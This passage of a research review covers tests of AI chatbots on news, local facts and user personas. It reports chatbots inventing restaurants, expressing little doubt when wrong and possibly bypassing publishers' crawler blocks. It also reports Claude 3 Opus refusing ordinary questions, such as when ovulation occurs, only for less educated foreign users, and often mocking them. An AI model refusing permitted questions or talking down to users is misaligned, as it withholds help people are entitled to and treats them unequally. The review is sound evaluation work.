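| All | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% of the questions right, a large improvement on earlier systems. On RealTime QA, a benchmark of weekly news questions, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024. Those questions came from English-language news quizzes, so the comparison is rough.

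The top scores in the table are too close to rank the chatbots reliably. Each score for one chatbot on one service is based on 350 questions, so chance could move it by about three points either way. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, and Suzgun and colleagues think this could have raised its score by up to about one point, which is more than its lead over Grok 4.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, including those that performed well overall, and the gap is much too large to be chance. Without GPT-4o mini, average accuracy was 84% in Hindi and between 92% and 95% for the other services. Grok 4 made seven times as many errors in Hindi as in Russian (14% against 2%), while GPT-5 made about twice as many (25% against 13%).

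### How one Hindi question went wrong

An assistant can follow its source and still get the answer wrong. One example is a question from 9 February, which in translation reads "What percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian?" The options were 5%, 7%, 10%, 12% and 15%, and BBC Hindi had reported 7%.

1. GPT-5 searched the web but apparently did not use the BBC Hindi article. It hardly ever cites the BBC in any language.
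2. It found an English-language site about the shipping industry. Such sites commonly put India's share at 10% to 12%.
3. The list of options included 10%, so the question gave no sign of a mismatch.
4. GPT-5 answered 10% and cited the shipping site.

The answer matches the cited page, so it would pass a groundedness test. The two figures differ because they cover different dates and different groups of seafarers.

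The test shows only that GPT-5's answer did not match the BBC's figure, not that 10% is false. An answer marked wrong may even be more accurate than the BBC's. Grok 4 calculated from season-by-season figures that the television drama *Dawson's Creek* had averaged 4.95 million viewers, and it chose "five million". This counted as wrong because the BBC had written "about six million". So the share of true answers may be a little higher than the scores.

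### How much English sources explain

Chatbots answered many Hindi questions, including the seafarer question, from English sources. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations. Of the three most cited Indian news sites, only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi. Across all six services, nine of the ten most cited sites were mainly in English.

Suzgun and colleagues argue that the chatbots understood Hindi well but failed to find the right pages. The best support comes from the tests with search off, where GPT-5 got about 60% of the Hindi questions right, compared with about 58% of the US and Canada ones. The Hindi questions were therefore no harder to answer from memory or by guessing. Turning search on added about 31 percentage points in English but only 15 in Hindi.

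Grok 4's citations support this. It cited BBC pages about eight or nine times a day for each of the other five services, but only twice a day for Hindi. Grok could evidently reach the BBC's website, so it must have either had more trouble finding the Hindi articles or ranked them lower.

Reliance on English sources cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, because the chatbots also relied on them in other languages without losing as much accuracy. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together supplied 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most cited Russian outlet, yet the chatbots got 89.9% of these questions right.

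The errors also had similar causes elsewhere. Pages on the right topic but with different details caused 38.5% of the errors in Hindi and 39.5% in French. Hindi had nearly twice as many errors, so these shares amount to roughly 170 wrong answers in Hindi and 90 in French. The higher number of errors in Hindi therefore seems to come from a shared problem occurring more often rather than from a problem specific to Hindi.

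Some of the gap may come from how the researchers ran the test. They sent every question from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust results to the user's location, so someone in India might get more Hindi pages. The citation evidence also comes mostly from four of the chatbots, because the researchers could not fully trace the coded links from the two Gemini models, which were the most accurate in Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues accept that several explanations remain possible. English coverage may be more plentiful, search engines may rank it higher, or the models may write queries that favour it.

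### Scores without the five options

The scores above depend heavily on the multiple-choice format. On 6 April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the chatbots one day's questions twice, once with the five options and once without. Removing the options more than doubled the error rate. Across 850 pairs of answers, the chatbots got 86.9% right with the options and 70.2% to 71.1% right without them, depending on which of three judge models marked the answers.

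Lucky guesses explain little of this, because a chatbot that answered 84% of the questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score about 87%. The options must also help in other ways. For example, a chatbot can use them as search terms or rule out those that conflict with what it has found.

The marking explains another part of the drop. A chatbot that finds nothing useful can still pick one of five options, but the judges marked answers such as "I could not find" as wrong. Such answers do not mislead anyone, so false statements increased less than errors did, though the published scores do not separate false statements from abstentions.

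The drop was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for GPT-4o mini, and the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro's figure leaves out Hindi and French because their data were incomplete. With only 25 questions per service, the results for single languages are very uncertain. For instance, GPT-5's drop of 32 points in Arabic amounts to eight questions.

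People rarely give a chatbot five answers to choose from, so 70% is a better guide to everyday accuracy on such details than 88%. Even 70% may be too high, because these questions were precise and correctly worded, and the chatbots did far worse on questions with a false premise.

### What journalists found in whole answers

A good answer about the news needs more than a single correct detail. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to assess whole answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in May and June 2025, when the free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the ChatGPT results are now mainly of historical interest.

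Journalists rated 2,709 answers on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. This raised the overall figure, which would be about 34% without Gemini. The difference was in sourcing, since all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

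The way the broadcasters asked may have made Gemini's sourcing look worse. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often replied with phrases like "according to CBC News" but linked to other sites or to none. The EBU suggests that the request may have prompted these phrases. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In February 2026, a newer version, Gemini 3 Flash, cited at least one page in 98.3% of its answers to Suzgun and colleagues, who had also asked for sources.

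Out-of-date information caused many of the factual errors. Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died in April. Fast-moving stories were especially difficult. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

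The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among answers to its own questions, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. That fall is too large to be chance, although some of the questions differed. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

### Why 90% accuracy and 45% with problems can both be true

The two studies asked for different things and counted different faults.

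| | BBC news questions (February 2026) | Broadcasters' test (May–June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | One detail from that day's news | "Is Trump starting a trade war?" |
| Form of answer | One of five options | Free text |
| A good result | The right option | No significant problem on any of five criteria |
| Systems | Six models, mostly leading ones, through APIs | Free versions of four assistants |
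| Headline result | 88% correct | 55% without a significant problem |

Comparing only accuracy removes most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, while the chatbots in the later study got almost 30% of the BBC questions wrong when they had no answer options to choose from. The journalists' figure is lower even though they tested older assistants, perhaps because several of their questions were easy, such as where Elon Musk is from.

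At least 25% of all the chatbot answers in the broadcasters' study had a significant problem but no significant inaccuracy. For example, an answer about the Los Angeles fires might get every fact right but credit CBC News while linking only to other organisations. It would be marked correct in a multiple-choice test, but the journalists would count it as a sourcing failure.

The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they are campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their work. A neutral panel might have been less harsh on an answer that wrongly named a broadcaster as its source. The broadcasters' study can't confirm the other study's findings about Hindi, because its 14 languages were all ones used by public media in Europe and North America.

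### Crediting the right outlet

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism of whether AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. Researchers took excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked eight tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

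The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. They seldom expressed doubt. ChatGPT, for example, misidentified 134 articles but signalled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 answers.

These results are out of date, and at least one of the problems has become less common. Grok 3's 200 answers included 154 citations that led to error pages. In the larger study by Seo and colleagues a year later, no more than 15.5% of any model's citations failed to open. The earlier study's task was also unusual, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask who published it.

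Bridgman and Owen asked more natural questions. They chose 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published in February 2026 and asked low-cost models from four companies about the same topics, with search on. When the question was general, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Depending on the model, only 1% to 16% of answers named the outlet that had published the chosen article.

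They then named the outlet in the question and asked the chatbot to cite its sources.

| | Links to a Canadian news site, general question | Links to a Canadian news site, outlet named and sources requested | Names the outlet, outlet named and sources requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 59% | 86% |
| Claude | 66% | 64% | 97% |
| Gemini | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| Grok | 45% | 91% | 74% |

Bridgman and Owen conclude that chatbots can credit news outlets and that companies choose not to make this the default. The naming rates are weak evidence for this, because a chatbot could be counted as crediting an outlet when it only repeated a name from the question. The share of answers with Canadian links is better evidence, because a chatbot could not copy a link in the same way. That share rose for ChatGPT and Grok, which suggests that a request can change which sources a chatbot shows, but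 it did not rise for Claude or Gemini.

Chatbots often credit an outlet that repeated a story instead of the one that reported it. In a small check of the public apps, Claude found facts that the Toronto Star had reported about a cancelled development at a shopping mall, but it credited the magazine Toronto Life. Of two French-language articles in the same check, the apps failed to find one and found the other only through an English version. This resembles what happened with Hindi, though two articles are too few to prove much.

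Answers to general questions covered some of an article's distinctive reporting in 54% (ChatGPT) to 81% (Gemini) of cases. About half of those answers differed from the article in some way. As with the Indian seafarers, a difference may come from another source and is not necessarily an error. The two judge models that checked for differences agreed only moderately.

### Blocking and licensing

A publisher can use a file on its website, called robots.txt, to ask AI companies not to collect its pages with automated programs known as crawlers. The file has no legal force, so it works only if companies comply. The BBC blocks some crawlers this way and has threatened legal action over the use of its content.

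The chatbots differed widely in how often they cited the BBC, even though every question in the February 2026 test came from a BBC story. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, also reports 6.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It attributes the differences at least as much to companies' policies on blocking and licensing as to the quality of their search. Grok has no publicly known agreement with the BBC.

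Access to the BBC probably helped on questions drawn from its articles, but a chatbot could do well without it. Claude got 90.4% of the questions right without ever citing the BBC, and Gemini 3 Flash beat Grok 4 while citing the BBC far less. Other outlets had usually published the same facts. A story covered by only one newsroom would be a harder test, because if that newsroom blocks the crawler, there may be no other page to find.

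Blocking a chatbot's crawler does not reliably keep a publisher's work out of the chatbot's answers. In the Tow Center test, Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. It may have ignored their instructions or found the text elsewhere. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of one of the newspaper's articles.

Paywalls made little difference. Bridgman and Owen found that chatbots covered an article's distinctive reporting in 64% of cases when the article was paywalled and 70% when it was free, a difference that could be due to chance. A free outlet usually had the same story, though some chatbots cited paywalled pages directly and reproduced long passages from them.

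Licensing deals let AI companies use a publisher's articles and often give them direct access, but in early 2025 these deals did not guarantee correct credit. Time had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers that the chatbots identified most accurately. The San Francisco Chronicle was covered by a deal with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of its ten excerpts. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of ten excerpts from the Texas Tribune, a Perplexity partner. These cases, with ten excerpts per publisher, are too few to show how much deals help on average.

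Disputes with publishers over content may also lead assistants to use weaker sources. In the broadcasters' test, Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages. CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian publishers suing OpenAI, and the EBU suggests the lawsuit may explain the heavy use of Wikipedia, though it has no direct evidence.

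## Local news and facts that depend on place

Local information is about one place, which may be a street, a county or a whole country, and matters mainly to the people who live there or visit. It includes a council's decisions, the restaurants in a neighbourhood and the deadline for fixing a mail ballot in Arizona.

AI assistants get local information wrong in three main ways. The examples use Eastmere, the invented town with the closed swimming pool, and the real city of Cardiff.

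| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant finds no good source | Only Eastmere's weekly newspaper reported the pool's new opening date. The search misses the story, and the assistant guesses a date. |
| A national or foreign source replaces the local one | A national newspaper lists Eastmere among towns that closed pools to save energy. The assistant repeats this, although the council closed the pool because of its roof. |
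| The assistant gives one place's rule as if it held everywhere | A patient in Cardiff asks what a prescription costs. The assistant gives the charge in England, although prescriptions in Wales are free. |

Only the guessed date would lower a groundedness score, because a reputable page could support the other two answers. A tester has to know the local facts to catch the errors in those two, which makes such tests slow and expensive. Researchers have good evidence on which countries' news outlets assistants use and on how often models invent restaurants, but very little on how accurately assistants report news from a town or county.

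### Domestic and foreign news in Latin America

In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) measured how often foreign news outlets take the place of domestic ones. They took 1,901 events from GDELT, a database that sorts worldwide news coverage into events. The events dated from 29 April to 29 May 2025 and involved Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, El Salvador, Haiti, Mexico, Peru or Venezuela. For each country, the researchers drew on both the most and the least reported events.

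The researchers used GPT-4o mini to turn each headline into a question, such as where on the Mexico–Puebla highway a truck robbery took place. They sent a total of 49,207 requests to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four language models with web search. They varied the language of the question and the user's location to imitate four types of user. For example, a "local" asks from the country in the news story and in that country's language, while a "foreigner" asks in English from the United States.

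For each response, they calculated the share of news outlets based in the country linked to the event. On average, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned to local users were domestic. The table shows how many percentage points each model's share was above or below the search engines' average for the same type of user.

| User | Location and language | Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | GPT-4o mini (2024) | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
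|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Event country, local language | −9.2 | −3.6 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
| Diaspora | US, local language | −4.1 | +1.5 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Tourist | Event country, English | +1.0 | +5.9 | −7.6 | −3.7 |
| Foreigner | US, English | −0.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 | +1.8 |

Local users got less domestic news from every model. With Perplexity, the share fell by more than a quarter, to about 30%. For the other users, some models gave more domestic news and others gave less, and three of the small differences (Claude's for tourists and foreigners, and GPT-4o mini's for the diaspora) could be due to chance.

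The choice of search engine also matters. Google returned less domestic news than Bing or Yahoo, and GPT-4o mini's shortfall for local users was not statistically significant when the researchers compared it with Google alone. Differences between countries were even larger. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where domestic outlets made up more than half of the news on average. Countries with more websites registered under their own domain, such as .br for Brazil, generally had higher shares of domestic news.

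Kerche and colleagues also measured how often a system cited the same outlets in different answers. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of shared outlets by the product of the number of outlets in each. If two answers cite four outlets each and have one in common, the overlap is 1/(4 × 4), or 1/16. A system whose pairs average 1/16 has an "effective number" of 16 outlets, because its answers overlap as much as if it drew evenly from a pool of 16.

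They conclude that language models generally use a narrower set of outlets than search engines. This is clearly true for English questions about events in a single country, where every model scored below every search engine. For local users the results are mixed. GPT-4o mini (16.1) and Perplexity (18.4) scored below Google (24.3), but Claude (29.2) and Grok (42.3) scored above it. Someone who switched from Google to Grok would have seen a wider range of outlets, with a smaller share of them domestic.

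The results for the two 2024 models are now mainly of historical interest. The underlying problem probably remains, since newer assistants also relied heavily on English-language pages to answer Hindi questions in February 2026.

### When a domestic source is no better

Kerche and colleagues did not check whether any answer was true, and a domestic source does not guarantee accuracy. The website of Stirling Council in Scotland, for example, gave an outdated figure of £8.86 a week for the payment to asylum seekers in catered accommodation, according to Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026). An assistant that cited the council for this figure would have given a wrong answer from a local, official source. The UK government sets these payments, so a national source would have been better.

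Some of the Latin American questions also had little to do with the country they were filed under. One question filed under Mexico is about a Kentucky Derby event in the Quad Cities, on the border between Iowa and Illinois. One filed under Brazil asks when Hamas would release an American-Israeli hostage. Another asks who had pushed for the release of a US Air Force veteran held in Venezuela, according to his family. The first six sources that Grok 3 gave for this question included Fox News, the New York Times and the Associated Press, but no Venezuelan outlet. American reporters probably had better access to the family than Venezuelan reporters did.

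Such questions lower the domestic share for both search engines and language models, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between the two. But they make 41.3% a doubtful estimate of how much domestic news people in these countries find about events at home.

Foreign coverage may leave out details that matter locally or use different figures, as the shipping website did in the question about Indian seafarers. But in a country where the government controls much of the press, a foreign outlet may be more reliable. Researchers would need to record both the accuracy of each answer and the origin of its sources to find out how often domestic sources improve an answer.

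### Restaurants that do not exist

Restaurant recommendations are easier to check, because whether a restaurant exists is a yes-or-no question. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, tested five models on 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, Chicago, Houston, New York and San Francisco. Each prompt asked for ten restaurants within five kilometres of a neighbourhood's centre and gave the user's age, sex, household income and whether they lived nearby or were visiting. Every combination of these details was used, making 320 user profiles per neighbourhood, and the study took nearly a million requests.

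The researchers looked up each name in a database of real venues compiled in 2024. They counted a name as invented if the database had no venue with a very similar name within about ten kilometres of the neighbourhood's centre. On average, 31.1% of names failed this check.

Newer models did better. The rate fell from 35.2% for GPT-4o mini to 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The overall average implies a rate of about 41% for the fifth model, Meta's Llama 3.3, released in 2024.

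Chen and colleagues counted each different name once, however often a model repeated it, so these rates do not mean that a quarter of the newer models' recommendations were fake. Suppose a model makes 3,200 recommendations for a neighbourhood using 100 different names, 24 of them invented. If it gives each real name 40 times, the invented names account for 160 recommendations, or 5%. The share of fake recommendations that users would see could be well below the published rate, or above it if the model repeats invented names more often than real ones.

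In New York, invented names were rarest in Manhattan and became more common towards several outer neighbourhoods. In Houston, they became more common with distance from the centre. When Chen and colleagues compared neighbourhoods on several characteristics at once, they found more invented names where restaurants had fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews, and where fewer residents had degrees. The number of visitors had by far the strongest association.

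Among otherwise similar neighbourhoods, richer ones had more invented names, so low income does not explain the pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that richer areas may have more small restaurants that residents know well but few people write about online.

#### Web search and verified lists

With web search, GPT-6 Luna invented significantly fewer names in only two of the five cities. Neighbourhoods with high rates of invented names without search also tended to have high rates with it (a correlation of 0.88).

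The age of the database may hide some of the benefit, because a restaurant that opened after 2024 would count as invented, and a model with live search is the most likely to name one. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the check with listings from 2026, and the new neighbourhood rates correlated almost perfectly with the old ones (0.986). This supports the comparison between neighbourhoods but is weak evidence about the overall rate, because the correlation would be just as high if every neighbourhood's rate had fallen by ten points.

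Providing a verified list had a much larger effect. In a second experiment, the prompt listed the names and addresses of 100 real restaurants and instructed the model to choose ten. The share of invented names fell to 0.0%. The models could evidently follow a list, but had trouble finding the right information without one. An assistant connected to a good business directory should rarely invent a restaurant, although it could still recommend one that has closed if the directory is out of date.

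Even with the list, 41.5% of restaurants, on average, got no recommendation from a given model for any of the 320 profiles. All five models left out the same 18.8%, compared with the 2.0% expected if their omissions were unrelated. A restaurant's number of Yelp reviews predicted whether the models recommended it far better than its Yelp rating did, which suggests that the models favour places people write about a lot over places people like.

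The user's description also affected which restaurants the models chose from the list. Compared with users who had household incomes below $25,000, those with incomes above $200,000 got restaurants where customers spent more than twice as much per transaction. Tourists got more expensive and more distant restaurants than local residents did. Users under 18 got cheaper and busier restaurants than adults did.

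Some of this is sensible, since richer people can afford to spend more. To test whether money explained all of it, Chen and colleagues gave every user the same budget, between $35 and $45 per person depending on the city. Of the 13 differences between groups that were significant without a budget, eight remained. The restaurants recommended to the richest users still cost $13.30 more per transaction than those recommended to the poorest. All the restaurants were real, so the differences affect which places people hear about, not whether the information is true.

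### County facts and county news

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested local knowledge directly, with 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Of these, 6,120 drew on census figures and other official statistics, 4,000 on local Reddit forums, and 4,662 on local news articles from April 2020 to December 2021. A judge model compared the answers with reference answers, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 96% of a sample of 200. For numerical questions, such as a county's median household income, an answer had to be within 2% of the reference figure to count as correct.

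The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| | Non-numerical questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 32.8 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8 | 12.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, search improved Gemini's score by 13.6 points, but that figure matches the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, without it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, search added 4.3 points on non-numerical questions and nothing on numerical ones.

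Search lowered GPT-4.1's score on non-numerical questions by 11.4 points. It also made the model more cautious, and 7.1% of its replies gave no real answer. Caution does not fully explain the drop, because GPT-4.1 would still have scored below 47% if all those replies had been correct. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model handled the retrieved pages badly. The questions may also have been unusually hard to search for, because many came from small outlets and forums that search engines cover poorly. The news was also several years old, so a search could easily have returned pages about later events in the same county.

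The very low numerical scores call for some caution, partly because a county's median income changes from year to year, so a model could fail the 2% test by giving a genuine figure for the wrong year. The scores also seem to come from only 226 of the roughly 3,000 numerical questions in the collection, since every published numerical score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 226. If 226 is right, search raised GPT-4.1 from 14 correct answers to 35.

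LocalBench is probably the closest thing to a direct test of county news, but it is a poor guide to how today's assistants handle it, because its published scores combine news with forum discussions and official statistics, and the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Tests of newer assistants include local news only incidentally. The local stories in the BBC test were ones that a national or international service had chosen to cover, and the "local" claims in the five-topic study were mostly rumours.

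Little is known about how accurately an assistant would report last night's council meeting. Public figures on how often people ask ChatGPT about local news are also hard to find, so it is unclear how many people any errors would affect.

### Rules that differ from place to place

Some questions have different correct answers in different places. For example, if a user asks "When does the school year start?", September is a reasonable answer in the United States but wrong in Australia.

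*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) introduces a test for this problem called LocalNewsQA, which has 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 countries, on subjects such as government, education and sport. All but 1,700 of the questions name the country. For those 1,700, the researchers supply the country separately and ask each question for two countries with different correct answers, to see whether the model changes its answer.

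Ordinary accuracy can hide a model's failure to adapt its answers to the country. A model that always answers "September" gets the American version of the school question right and the Australian one wrong, so its accuracy is 50% even though it gives the same answer for both countries. Scoring the two versions as a pair reveals the failure.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained and tested small research models on news articles. Even when the prompt included the country, a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) favoured the right answer for both countries in only 21.4% of pairs. A second model, trained on the same articles with each one's web address, country and continent attached, did so in 24.1% of pairs. For models with 1 billion parameters, the same change raised the figure from 6.0% to 7.8%.

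Commercial chatbots are far larger and can search the web, so they would probably do much better. The method would also work well for testing them. A tester could ask an assistant the same question from two countries and check whether both answers were right.

#### The four nations of the UK

Current chatbots make this kind of mistake. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules on many subjects, including health, schools and some elections. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is the first report from a benchmark run by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. For ten weeks, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

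Fact-checkers scored the answers on five criteria:

- factuality, which covers accurate claims and a fair account of the evidence
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness, including whether the chatbot recognises that its information may be out of date
- consistency over time and between different wordings
- civic responsibility, such as balance on democratic questions

Where rules differ between the four nations, several chatbots presented those from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* reports the false claim that voters needed ID in the 2026 Scottish election, which may have the same cause. Voters in Scotland must show photo ID at UK general elections but not at elections to the Scottish Parliament.

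A chatbot can avoid the mistake by asking where the user lives or by giving the rule for each nation. Giving every rule makes the answer longer but works even if the user doesn't reply. A chatbot could also use the user's location, but that would fail someone in London asking for a parent in Glasgow.

The other results were mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old policies or figures as current, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. Repeating the questions every day for ten weeks can reveal changes that a single test would miss, but 22 questions can cover only a few of the rules that vary within the UK.

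#### Questions about public services

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, studied a wider range of official information with its benchmark CitizenQuery-UK (2026). A "citizen query" is a question about government policies, guidance or services that apply to the person asking, for example on benefits, taxes or immigration. The ODI warns that errors in such answers could do serious harm that nobody notices. Someone wrongly told that they do not qualify for a benefit may never apply, so no official would have a reason to correct them.

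The quality of answers varied greatly for every model the ODI tested, with a "long tail" of poor ones. An average score hides this variation. If one chatbot gets 90% of the details right in every answer, and another gives nine perfect answers and one that is entirely wrong, both average 90%, but the second would be more useful to most people and disastrous for a few. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, argued at the launch event that tests should judge trustworthiness from the point of view of the person relying on the answer.

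The ODI also gave the models examples of the kind of answer it wanted, a common way to improve results. The answers instead became shorter and less accurate, and focused on information that GOV.UK, the UK government's website, did not support.

GOV.UK is a sensible standard for UK-wide subjects such as capital gains tax. It is less suitable for health or schools, where the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own rules and publish them on their own websites. If a user asks about prescription charges without saying where the patient lives, an answer that gives only England's charge could pass a test based on GOV.UK alone and still misinform a patient in Wales.

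## Users described by who they are

Users in Cardiff and London should get different answers about prescription charges, but the same answer about which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge. To test whether personal details change answers that should stay the same, researchers add an inquiry persona, a description of the person asking, to the question. For example, a tester might write "I am an orthodontist" and then ask about the gorge.

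A user who says "I am an orthodontist" has only described themselves, so the model should still answer from everything it knows. Giving the model a role, as in "You are an orthodontist," instructs it to answer as an orthodontist would, and many orthodontists could not name the river.

### When the answer should change

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that an assistant may adapt its phrasing and complexity to the user but should keep the factual content the same. If a nurse and a first-time parent ask about giving honey to a baby, the assistant might explain bacterial spores to the nurse and give the parent a single plain sentence, but it should tell both to wait until the baby is 12 months old.

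The principle is harder to apply when a personal detail affects the right answer.

| Question | Detail about the user | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| What will my prescription cost? | Lives in Cardiff, not London | Yes, because prescriptions are free in Wales |
| Can I take aspirin for a fever? | Is 14, not 40 | Yes, because aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children and teenagers |
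| Can I take ibuprofen for a headache? | Has kidney disease | Yes, because ibuprofen can make the disease worse |
| Which river flows through the Iron Gate? | Is an orthodontist | No |

These cases fit the principle if a relevant detail counts as part of the question. For example, "Can a 14-year-old take aspirin for a fever?" has one correct answer, whoever asks it. A tester who is unsure whether a detail matters can add it to the question and ask an expert, such as a pharmacist, whether the answer changes.

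Some details about a user only change how likely something is to be true of them. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, point out that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but are heart attack symptoms for many women. An assistant that urges more women than men to get help for these symptoms may be giving good advice. But they can be signs of a heart attack in men too, so it would be dangerous to tell men not to worry.

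An assistant can fail by changing an answer for no good reason or by ignoring a detail about the user that should change it. Most tests catch only the first kind of failure, because researchers choose questions whose answers are the same for everyone. An assistant that ignored every personal detail would get a perfect score on such a test, but could still tell someone with kidney disease to take ibuprofen, which can make the disease worse.

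### Education, English and country of origin

The best-known evidence of unequal answers comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. These models are now several generations old, so the results are historical, although MIT News reported them in February 2026 in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, after the researchers presented the paper at an AI conference.

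The researchers put a short biography before each multiple-choice question. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. One biography described Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard PhD. Another described Alexei, from a small Russian village, who had little schooling and wrote imperfect English.

To isolate the effect of education, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for those pairs.

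| | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
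| Llama 3 8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's accuracy was much lower for a user who was both less educated and Iranian than for a user with only one of those traits. On science questions, having less education lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for the American user and by 25.5 points for the Iranian user. Among the more educated users, Claude was slightly more accurate for the Iranian than for the American.

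GPT-4's scores changed very little in this comparison. In a separate comparison of less educated users from the United States, Iran and China, they fell by up to 3 points.

Llama 3's results do not show a consistent bias against less educated users. It got 67% of the science questions right for the educated American, which was worse than for the less educated one. In another part of the study, which based its biographies on those of real PhD students, it got 89% to 90% right for educated Americans. The text of the biography evidently affected this small model's accuracy more than the level of education described.

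Claude's refusals followed the same pattern as its accuracy. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, 3.6% of those asked without a biography, and 3.0% to 3.8% of those from every other group. It refused to answer questions on some subjects, including nuclear power, drugs, female health and the 9/11 attacks, specifically for less educated users from Iran or Russia. For example, it declined to tell the Russian villager when ovulation usually occurs but answered the same question for other users.

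Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. Some of these replies look like a different failure, in which the model treats the user's biography as a role to play. In one, Claude wrote that its own schooling had covered mostly "readin', writin' and 'rithmetic", and in another it explained that people "in my village" do not worry about investments. The effect on the user is the same, but the remedy may differ. Separating the biography from the question more clearly might prevent role confusion without changing how the model treats people.

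The biographies were also exaggerated. Language models wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting stereotypes may have inflated the effects.

### When the user does not fit the question

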